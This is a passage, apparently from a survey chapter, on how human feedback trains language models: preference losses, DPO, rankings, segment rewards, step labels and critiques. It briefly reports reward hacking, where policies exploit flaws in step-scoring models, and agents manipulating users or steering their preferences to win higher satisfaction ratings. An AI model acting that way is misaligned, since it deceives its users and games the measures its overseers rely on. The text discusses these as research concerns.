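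*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the model has no category for ties and assumes that preferences are consistent. Suppose that every annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The model's best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, even though the annotators were unanimous. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a useful approximation that gives a simple loss, not as a claim that human values really are single numbers.

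### Preference strength as a margin

The Bradley–Terry loss treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, asked annotators at Meta's vendors to say how much better the chosen answer was: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. They then subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap, with larger margins for stronger preferences:

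$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

With a margin of 1, a gap of 1 between the two scores gives a loss of 0.69, the same as equal scores give in the ordinary version. The scores have to be 2 apart before the loss falls to 0.31. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the annotator saw a large difference between the answers.

Touvron and colleagues found that the margin made their helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two answers clearly differed. Its accuracy on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons still depended heavily on how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. The model picked the annotator's choice in 80.7% of pairs marked significantly better, 67.5% of those marked better, 60.9% of those marked slightly better and 54.7% of the rest. Annotators also agreed with each other less on the close pairs,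 so noise in their judgments probably explains much of the model's lower accuracy there. The overall accuracy of 63.2% understates how well the model did on the pairs where the choice mattered most.

The team trained a second reward model for safety because a detailed answer to a dangerous request can be both helpful and unsafe. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model picked the preferred answer in 94.3% of the pairs where one answer was marked significantly better, while the helpfulness model did so in 89.9%. Separate models also avoid combining different qualities into one score, and unlike five ratings, they let each group of annotators follow its own guidelines.

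### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train on comparisons without either a reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the exact solution to the usual training objective, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the same equation can be solved for the reward:

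$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impossible in practice. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Replacing the ideal policy $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and combining the two logarithms that remain, gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

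$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Bigg(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,/\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Bigg)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the policy's own change in probability in place of a reward model's score. With $\beta = 0.1$, predicting a 73% preference requires the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to rise about 22,000-fold. The change per token can still be small, because the probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens. If the whole change came from a preferred answer of 200 tokens, each token would become about 5% more likely.

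Because of the formula it uses, DPO can produce a policy that favours the answer most annotators rejected. If 60% of annotators prefer A, 40% prefer B and $\beta = 0.1$, the best DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 58. If the reference model was more than 58 times as likely to give B, the finished policy still gives B more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues criticise DPO for this and show that a KTO update moves the policy towards the majority's choice. The two methods differ less than this suggests, because DPO also moves the policy towards A but stops before A becomes more likely than B. It stops there because of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so ordinary reinforcement learning with the same $\beta$ would stop in the same place.

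DPO learns only from the pairs it has, while a reward model can score new answers as the policy changes. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with three variants of DPO and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge to compare answers and corrects for their length, the original model scored 38.1, the DPO models between 40.4 and 41.1, PPO 43.8 and REINFORCE 57.6. The methods differed in their data as well as their loss, because the DPO models learned from answers written mostly by other models, while the reinforcement learning runs used the policy's own.

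### Rankings of several answers

An annotator who has already read one prompt can judge several answers to it for less effort than the same number of answers to different prompts. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to a full ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best answer, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. For $K$ answers in order from best to worst, the probability is

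$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Suppose three answers have scores of 1.3, 0.4 and 0. The first has a 60% chance of being ranked first. Once it is removed, the second has a 60% chance of beating the third. The probability of this ranking is therefore about 36%, compared with 17% if the annotator ordered the answers at random. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes. The corresponding loss is the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability.

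OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT but broke them up into pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36. The loss for one prompt is the average Bradley–Terry loss over all its pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

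The sum runs over every pair in which the contractor placed $y_w$ above $y_l$. Dividing by the number of pairs, $\binom{K}{2}$, stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass, beginning to memorize the training answers instead of learning what made some better than others. Each of nine answers appears in eight pairs, so one pass used the same answer for up to eight separate updates. The team solved the problem by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update. The reward model then also had to process each answer only once, because the nine scores were enough to calculate all 36 comparisons. Its accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably.

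Splitting a ranking into pairs is simple, but it treats each pair as a new judgment even though the pairs contain overlapping evidence. If a contractor misplaces one answer out of nine, several pairs can be wrong together. Plackett–Luce treats the ranking as one series of choices, but a mistake early in the ranking still affects its loss. Later projects often avoided long rankings. Touvron and colleagues chose two-answer comparisons for Llama 2 mainly to cover a wider variety of prompts.

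### Experiments that compare the formats

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that turning two ratings into a preference usually gave a different result from asking for the preference directly, so ratings and comparisons don't measure the same thing. They used Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to generate five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better answer in a pair or declared a tie. For 500 of the pairs, four human workers also made each judgment.

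Preferences inferred from the ratings differed from those given directly for 59.4% of pairs judged by people and 58% of those judged by GPT-3.5. The human figures give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.11. In most of the human mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. These made up 45% of all human-judged pairs, while the two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2%. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

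In the human test, 13 workers gave the ratings and a different 13 made the comparisons, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between the workers. Even within the comparison format, one worker matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. GPT-3.5 judged in both formats, so its inconsistency is better evidence that the format matters. But the researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed its preference, which created extra mismatches.

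Bansal and colleagues offer two explanations for why ratings and comparisons sometimes disagree. The first is that the answers in inconsistent pairs were closer in quality. Human ratings of the two answers differed by 1.28 points on average where the formats chose opposite winners, compared with 1.58 where they chose the same one. The second is that people attend to different qualities when they rate and when they compare, though the evidence for any particular shift of attention is weaker. According to the paper's abstract, raters favoured dense answers while people making comparisons favoured accurate ones. But in the example the paper discusses, the annotators who compared the answers preferred the denser one, and the raters marked it down for its density.

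The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the picks against answers from OpenAI's DaVinci-003. When people made direct comparisons, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time, the ratings version 39.2% and the comparison version 45.1%. When people gave ratings instead, the ratings version improved on Alpaca by 5 points and the comparison version by 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback. The comparison version's lead in direct comparisons is substantial, but the ratings version's 0.7-point lead under ratings could easily be chance with 553 instructions.

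HelpSteer2-Preference removed the main confound in that experiment by having the same annotators both rate and compare answers. After rating two answers, they chose the better one, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down their reasons. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. The overall preference for each pair, which combined the three most similar votes, had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

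Agreement was much closer than Bansal and colleagues found, but the design encouraged it. An annotator who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second, and averaging and filtering removed much of the remaining noise. Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to separate answers of similar quality, while a direct comparison makes people look for a difference. Survey researchers similarly found in 2000 that forced choices produced more differentiated answers than rating scales.

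Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then trained reward models on each format, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model. They also tried a loss that multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. This has the same effect as repeating a strong preference up to three times in the data. Unlike a margin, it doesn't require the scores to be any particular distance apart.

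| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, direction only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley–Terry weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well once the loss accounted for the strength of the preference. The researchers conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses everything the annotators recorded. In early tests, a Bradley–Terry model did worse when trained on preferences derived from ratings than on preferences collected directly. The margin that had helped Llama 2 did not improve results here.

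The small differences in the table deserve little weight. The researchers used scores on RewardBench itself to choose the learning rate and saved version of each model, which favours whichever method happened to do well on that test. The gain from using both formats is more convincing because it fits the evidence that comparisons separate answers with equal ratings, but using both means paying for two kinds of judgment.

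### What current reward modelling has kept

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook from August, calls the Bradley–Terry loss the most common objective for reward models. It says comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit naturally into models of choice. Single labels are also still used. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and cites KTO's tolerance of unbalanced labels as one of its advantages.

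Much of the newer work tries to recover information that a bare comparison loses. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) supports combining comparisons with ratings of several qualities by proving that reducing the squared error of the ratings also lowers an upper bound on the model's errors in ordering pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each possible score, so a reward model can represent uncertainty about an answer. Bradley–Terry is a special case of that approach. *ResponseRank* estimates the strength of a preference from how long the annotator took to decide, so the annotator doesn't have to report it.

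None of these methods gives the model the annotator's reason for a preference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a Bradley–Terry model therefore tends to learn superficial features that correlate with the preferred answers.

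## Judgments on single steps and passages

Suppose a model answers a question in ten sentences, and the sixth is false. An annotator who rejects the answer may be reacting to that one sentence, but the standard update makes all ten less likely. Working out which part of a long output led to its reward is called the credit assignment problem.

Training on whole-answer verdicts can identify a false sentence, but only by averaging over many answers. Suppose a model writes ten-sentence answers and gets each sentence wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, and annotators reject any answer that contains an error. They always reject an answer whose sixth sentence is false, but they also reject 61% of the answers whose sixth sentence is true, because of an error elsewhere. With thirty sentences, that figure rises to 95%, and a verdict on the whole answer provides almost no information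 about any one sentence.

An annotator who marks a false sentence shows the developer where the error is. The developer can then apply a penalty at that point in the text or have the sentence rewritten.

### Rewards at the end of each segment

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers to ambiguous factual questions. Each question came with Wikipedia passages to use in answering it. Crowd workers then marked the errors in one of the model's answers to each of 2,853 further questions.

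The researchers sorted the errors into three categories and trained a separate reward model for each. The size of the unit of text that each model scores depends on the category.

| Error category | Unit judged | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, cut at commas and semicolons | +1 or -1 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or -1 | 0.5 |
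| Missing information | Whole answer | A score | 0.3 |

The third category, missing information, applies to the whole answer because workers can't mark a passage that isn't there. The researchers trained its reward model on pairs of answers, ordering each pair by how much information the answers lacked and using the workers' corrected versions as a guide.

During reinforcement learning, each reward model gives its score at the last token of each of its segments. The reward for token $t$ is

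$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[t = T_j^k\big]\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

- $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$ of answer $y$, and $w_k$ is that model's weight.
- $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else.
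- The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, applied token by token.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model is asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. Its first sentence says that water takes longer to boil there, which is relevant but false, so the sentence gets 0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2. The second says that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is relevant and true, so it gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The model gets another 0.3 at the end because the answer is complete. A single preference score might instead give the whole answer -0.35.

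The learning algorithm, PPO, then spreads these rewards over the tokens. It credits each token based on the difference between the rewards that arrive from that token on and what a second network had predicted, with less weight on more distant differences. With the researchers' settings, a difference counts at most 36% as much for a token 20 places earlier, and at most 5% as much for one 60 places earlier. Tokens after the false sentence are not penalized for it.

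For comparison, the same workers compared four answers to each question in all six possible pairs, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on those preferences. Each kind of annotation took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, workers found fewer errors of fact and relevance in answers from the model trained on segment rewards than in answers from the model trained on preferences. They also judged the first model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Training on preferences also reduced factual errors, but it made the model produce more irrelevant and repetitive text than it had before reinforcement learning.

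The difference in overall quality was smaller. Workers preferred the segment-trained model's answer in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and the other model's in 24.5% (49 answers), with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce this gap. The ordinary method was also a weak baseline. Its reward model picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of new pairs, barely better than guessing, while the completeness model was right in 70.9% of its own pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall comparisons of long answers are ambiguous. That is plausible, but a stronger preference model might have closed some of the gap.

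Separate rewards also gave the researchers some control over the model's behaviour. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average answer from 110 to 75 tokens, but made answers less factual and less complete. The policy copied long stretches of the passages when trained without the relevance model, and gave direct answers with invented facts when trained without the factuality model. Even with passages marked, someone still has to decide how much a digression matters compared with an error.

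The question-answering experiment changed both what people judged and where in the text the reward arrived. A second experiment, on toxic text, used a single judge, the toxicity detector Perspective. It scored the output of GPT-2 large either once at the end or after every sentence. In the second case, the reward for each sentence was the drop in the toxicity score, which was negative if the score rose. These rewards add up to the single final reward, apart from a constant, so both methods favour the same texts and differ only in when the reward arrives.

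Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. The sentence-reward run also used a weaker penalty for drift, so the timing of the rewards may not explain the whole difference. The outputs had at most 48 tokens, so the experiment didn't test long answers, where timing should matter most.

### Labels on steps of reasoning

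Mathematical reasoning divides naturally into steps, and a program can check the final answers. This made mathematics the obvious place to compare outcome feedback, given only on the final result, with process feedback, given on the steps that led to it. The two best-known experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used models far weaker than current ones.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on grade-school word problems. For the outcome version, the model wrote its own solutions, and they trained it on those that ended in the right number. For the process version, they trained it on complete solutions written by people.

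Annotators also labeled steps by finding the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was wrong or that made the right answer unreachable unless the model undid it. All earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, enough to train a process reward model, which scores each step. An outcome reward model learned only from whether the final answer was right.

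The two approaches had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% for the outcome version and 22.3% for the process version. When an outcome reward model helped to choose among 96 solutions, the rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8%.

The models differed more in their reasoning. The best model trained directly on final answers, without human-written solutions, made at least one faulty step in 12.4% of the solutions where its final answer was right. The best process-based model did so in 3.8%. In one faulty solution, to a problem about how many face masks someone uses in two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer of 12.

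The step labels explain little of this, because the process-based model had also trained on human-written solutions. The outcome method reached 3.7% when it started from those same solutions, and training against an outcome reward model reached 3.4%. The figures are also noisy, since the 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one annotator or two must mark a step as faulty.

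Outcome reward models did surprisingly well because they had learned to check steps, even though they were trained only on final-answer labels. Their predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer itself. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers. In other settings, bad behaviour can be rewarded. For example, a model that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

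In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their annotators labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems.

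The team mostly showed annotators solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so labeling that step was likely to improve the model. In a later simulation, labels were about 2.6 times as efficient when solutions were selected this way rather than at random.

Training used the step labels only up to the first mistake. They therefore added nothing to a label on the whole solution when the solution was correct, and only the location of the first mistake when it was incorrect. In a ten-step solution, that location provides at most 3.3 bits of information.

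The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution, so one low estimate makes the whole score low. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of those estimates drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17.

For each of 500 test problems, each reward model picked one of 1,860 solutions. The process model's picks were right 78.2% of the time and the outcome model's 72.4%. Taking the most common answer was right 69.6% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%.

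These results don't compare the two kinds of feedback on equal terms, because the outcome model was trained on different solutions, about ten times as many, which the team had sampled without the selection described above. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they labelled the same solutions both ways, with the large process model replacing the annotators. Training on process labels gave better results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, even when the outcome labels also came from the large model, which could mark down a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

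This is good evidence that step labels train a better reward model for judging solutions, but weaker evidence that they train a better policy, because the team never used the reward model for reinforcement learning. Choosing among finished solutions also demands less of a reward model than training a policy to raise its score.

Datasets differ in what a step label means, which makes their results harder to compare. Lambert points out that the label usually records whether a step is correct, not whether the solution is on the right path. There is also no obvious way to judge a step that comes after an error. The benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025) counts every step that builds on an error as incorrect, while *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the problem by predicting only where the first error occurs.

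### When outcome feedback is enough

Step labels locate errors, but a developer with enough outcome data may be able to work out the locations. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analysed when this is possible. They assume that each step $h$ has a hidden reward that depends on the situation $s_h$ and the action $a_h$, and that the outcome $R$ is the sum of these rewards over all $H$ steps. The developer sees only the totals and looks for the step rewards that fit them best:

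$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is one recorded sequence of situations and actions. The method resembles working out the price of each item in a shop from the totals on many receipts. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

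- $J(\pi)$ is the true average total reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average according to the estimated step rewards.
- $n$ is the number of recorded sequences, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration.
- $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did so.
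- The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

Surprisingly, $C$ measures how well the data cover single steps, even when the developer sees only totals for whole sequences. Suppose travellers turn left or right at random at each of ten junctions. Only one in 1,024 turns left every time, but half turn left at any given junction, so $C$ is 2 instead of 1,024 for the route that always turns left. Doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data for the same bound, which is far better than the exponential growth researchers had feared.

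The saving depends on different routes passing through the same junctions, which never happens in a language model. The model's situation is the whole text so far, including every earlier choice, so by the tenth choice $C$ is back at 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level training. With $C$ this large, the bound guarantees little about either kind of feedback. Real models also generalize between similar texts, which $C$ doesn't capture, so the theorem can't be used to determine how much step labels help them.

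It also concerns only how well a policy does on the outcome, and the solution with two days in a day gets full marks on that measure. Uesato and colleagues found nearly equal final-answer errors but a large difference in reasoning errors, which is what one would expect if outcome feedback is enough for good outcomes. They advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

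### Automatic labels and the actions of agents

In most later work, researchers have tried to get step labels without paying people for them. If a program can check final answers, the model can finish a solution many times from a given step, and the share of those solutions that reach the correct answer becomes the step's label. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) contrasts these fractional labels with human labels, which are 0 or 1.

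If a step's reward is the success rate after it, a step that lowers the chance of success can still earn a positive reward. Suppose the chance of success falls from 90% before a step to 50% after it. Rewarding the success rate gives the step +0.5, while rewarding the change gives it -0.4. Jia and colleagues prove that maximizing the change leads to the best policy, while maximizing the success rate itself can lead to a worse one.

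The labels also depend on which model finishes the solution. A correct step in a very hard problem may get 0% because the model can't complete the rest, and a wrong step may get a high percentage because the model later corrects the error. *FreePRM* (2025) describes human step labels as high in quality but expensive, and automatic ones as noisy and computationally intensive. Other methods have a language model judge the steps directly. *ScalePRM* (2025) doesn't use known answers and instead uses more computation for verification.

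In published research, human step labels now mostly support automatic labelling. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), they provide benchmarks and often the seed data for larger automatic datasets. They are also used to spot-check automatic labels. For *PRO-Step* (2026), the model QwQ-32B labelled the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions. The researchers labelled 50 of the runs by hand and found 84% agreement. A check of that size can reveal that a labeller is badly wrong, but is too small to reveal failures on rare cases.

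A reward model trained on cheaper labels can still be over-optimized. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic flaws in the scoring model, with no real gain in reasoning. Scoring each step also gives the policy more scores per answer to exploit.

Agents carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or editing files, and these actions are harder to label than the steps of a mathematical solution. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* lists rewards for each tool call, for intermediate goals and for the whole run, and notes that the environment can check some tool calls. But a call can succeed without helping the task. If an agent looking for a bug opens an irrelevant file, the action may have wasted time or sensibly ruled something out. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that the correctness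 of a single action is not clear-cut in such settings, so developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty wherever the correctness of intermediate steps is ambiguous.

People's judgments of actions may still help keep an agent from manipulating its users. An agent rewarded for users' eventual satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that if people judge each action on its own merits, the agent gets no reward for later changes in the users. Estimating an action's value from outcomes would remove this protection.

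### Marked passages as instructions for rewriting

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used marks to produce better answers instead of rewards. They had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about documents from Yelp, news sites, Wikipedia and AI research. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered each question twice.

Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in both answers, ticked reasons from a list and then chose the better answer. The list came from a pilot study and included "too wordy" and "factually wrong". The dataset covers 277 answers, with 145 liked passages and 1,303 disliked ones, an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer.

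Llama then revised its own answers one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and could change the surrounding text where necessary. An answer with four disliked passages produced a chain of five versions, including the original. The researchers trained the model to prefer later versions to earlier ones, using direct preference optimization or a closely related method. They tried several ways of picking pairs from the chain and compared the results with training on the annotators' ordinary choices between two answers.

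| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the final versions only | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original against first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against final version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version against the next, sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each version against the next, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

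Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. A model at 1634 should beat one at 1465 about 73% of the time, and one at 1612 about 53% of the time.

The human ratings rest on 263 comparisons of answers to only 40 prompts, or about a dozen comparisons for each pair of the seven models. The 95% interval for the lead of stepwise edits over ordinary comparisons runs from 4 to 247 points, equivalent to a win rate of 51% to 81%. The gap between stepwise edits and full rewrites could easily be zero. The AI judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. Its ratings put stepwise edits 207 to 291 points ahead of ordinary comparisons, but still could not distinguish them from full rewrites.

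The models trained on edits may also have had an advantage because they all first learned to imitate the final versions, which the model trained on ordinary comparisons did not. Imitation alone left the rating almost unchanged, at 1377 against 1383 for the original model, so it probably doesn't explain their lead directly. It may still have prepared them to learn more from the pairs that followed.

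A more serious gap is that the researchers didn't train a model on rewrites made without human marks. Llama might have improved its answers almost as much if they had simply asked it to, in which case little of the benefit would come from the annotators' marks. CH-Wang and colleagues say they haven't tested marks supplied by a model. They also don't know whether the method would improve a frontier model, which has fewer obvious faults to correct than one with 8 billion parameters.

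The timing result is more robust. Annotators took 419 seconds to compare two answers and 455 seconds when they also marked them up. The marking added only 9% to the time, presumably because annotators spend most of their time reading the question, the document and both answers. Marking would probably take a larger share of the time on short answers.

The researchers also calculate that their method produces training pairs more than nine times as fast, since each marked-up pair of answers yields about ten pairs of versions. That figure overstates the advantage, because successive versions of one answer are nearly identical, and using all 1,303 pairs instead of a sample of 277 raised the human rating by only 14 points. The researchers caution against simply counting pairs.

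### Agreement on passages

The two studies of marked passages seem to contradict each other about whether annotators agree. Wu and colleagues say that their workers agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better, but give no figure for the comparisons. Two workers gave the same verdict on relevance for 83% of sentence parts, on factual errors for 92% of sentences and on completeness for 85% of answers. CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on comparisons, with a kappa of 0.47, but negligible agreement on exact passages and reasons.

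The studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues also found little agreement on exactly where an error begins and ends, so they converted the marks into yes-or-no labels on fixed segments. Two workers who highlight different words in the same false sentence then count as agreeing. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't change the results much. Given how common each error was in the training data, kappa would be roughly 0.66 for relevance and 0.60 for completeness.

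CH-Wang and colleagues, by contrast, let annotators mark as much or as little as they liked and choose among dozens of reasons. Suppose an answer has twenty passages that deserve criticism and each annotator marks five of them at random. Two annotators would share only one or two marks on average, even if each would accept all of the other's. The researchers believe something like this happened and treat the variation as information about what different people want. They didn't ask annotators to review each other's marks, so some of the variation may still be noise.

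How annotators' marks should be collected depends on how they will be used. Training a reward model to score segments requires every annotator to answer the same question about every segment, because otherwise the data don't distinguish an approved sentence from one that nobody assessed. When the marks are used to rewrite an answer, one annotator's complaint is enough, provided that fixing it improves the answer for other people too.

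## Written critiques and edits

An annotator who responds to an answer about autumn leaves with "the pigment is there all summer" has explained what is wrong and most of what would fix it. But a training algorithm can't use that comment directly, because it needs either a score to raise or a text to make more likely. The comment isn't a score, and making it more likely would teach the model to write critiques instead of correct explanations.

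Developers therefore convert the critique into a form they can train on. They can have a person or a model rewrite the answer to address the critique, then train on the result. They can reduce the critique to a score or a preference, which an ordinary reward model can learn from. Or they can train the model to predict the critique itself. An edit needs less conversion because it is already a better answer, and developers can also compare it with the original.

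### Critiques turned into revised answers

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected more than 34,000 human critiques at OpenAI, nearly all with a matching revision. Contractors read a passage and several summaries, mostly written by a model, of one aspect of it. They wrote a separate critique for each flaw in a summary, starting with the worst, and then fixed the flaws in that order. Each revision built on the previous one, so a summary with three critiques had three successive revisions. For example, one summary set a story in a medieval kingdom. A contractor wrote that it should mention that the setting is a video game, and revised the summary to place the kingdom in Minecraft.

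The researchers trained one model to imitate all of this work, including writing, criticizing and revising summaries. Large models could improve their own summaries, while small ones gained little or nothing. But critiques led to better revisions only when the model wrote several and used the one it judged most helpful. Writing several revisions without any critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well, so although models could use critiques, the experiment didn't show that they needed them.

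Contractors who saw the model's critiques found flaws in 78% of its summaries, compared with 54% for those who worked alone. When human-written summaries contained a deliberately hidden flaw, contractors found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used human critiques to improve a model's first answers. Their method, imitation learning from language feedback, has four steps:

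1. A model writes a summary $x_0$ of a Reddit post $c$.
2. An annotator writes a critique $f$ of the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. A model that sees the post, the summary and the critique writes five revisions, $x_1^1$ to $x_1^5$. The same model then answers yes or no to whether each revision incorporates the critique, and the probability of "yes" becomes the revision's score $R$.
4. The developer trains a model to write the best revision from the post alone.

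In symbols, the last two steps are

$$x_1^{*} = \arg\max_{i}\, R(x_1^i \mid x_0, f, c), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(x_1^{*} \mid c)$$

The critique doesn't appear in the loss $\mathcal{L}$. It affects training only through the revision it led to, so the finished model can write a good summary without one.

The researchers collected critiques of 5,000 summaries and trained a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Judges then compared each method's summaries with summaries written by people.

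| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, no further training | 22.5% |
| Imitation of that model's first summaries | 27.3% |
| Imitation of human summaries | 28.9% |
| Imitation of revisions | 31.3% |
| Imitation of revisions, then best of 64 chosen by a reward model | 50.8% |

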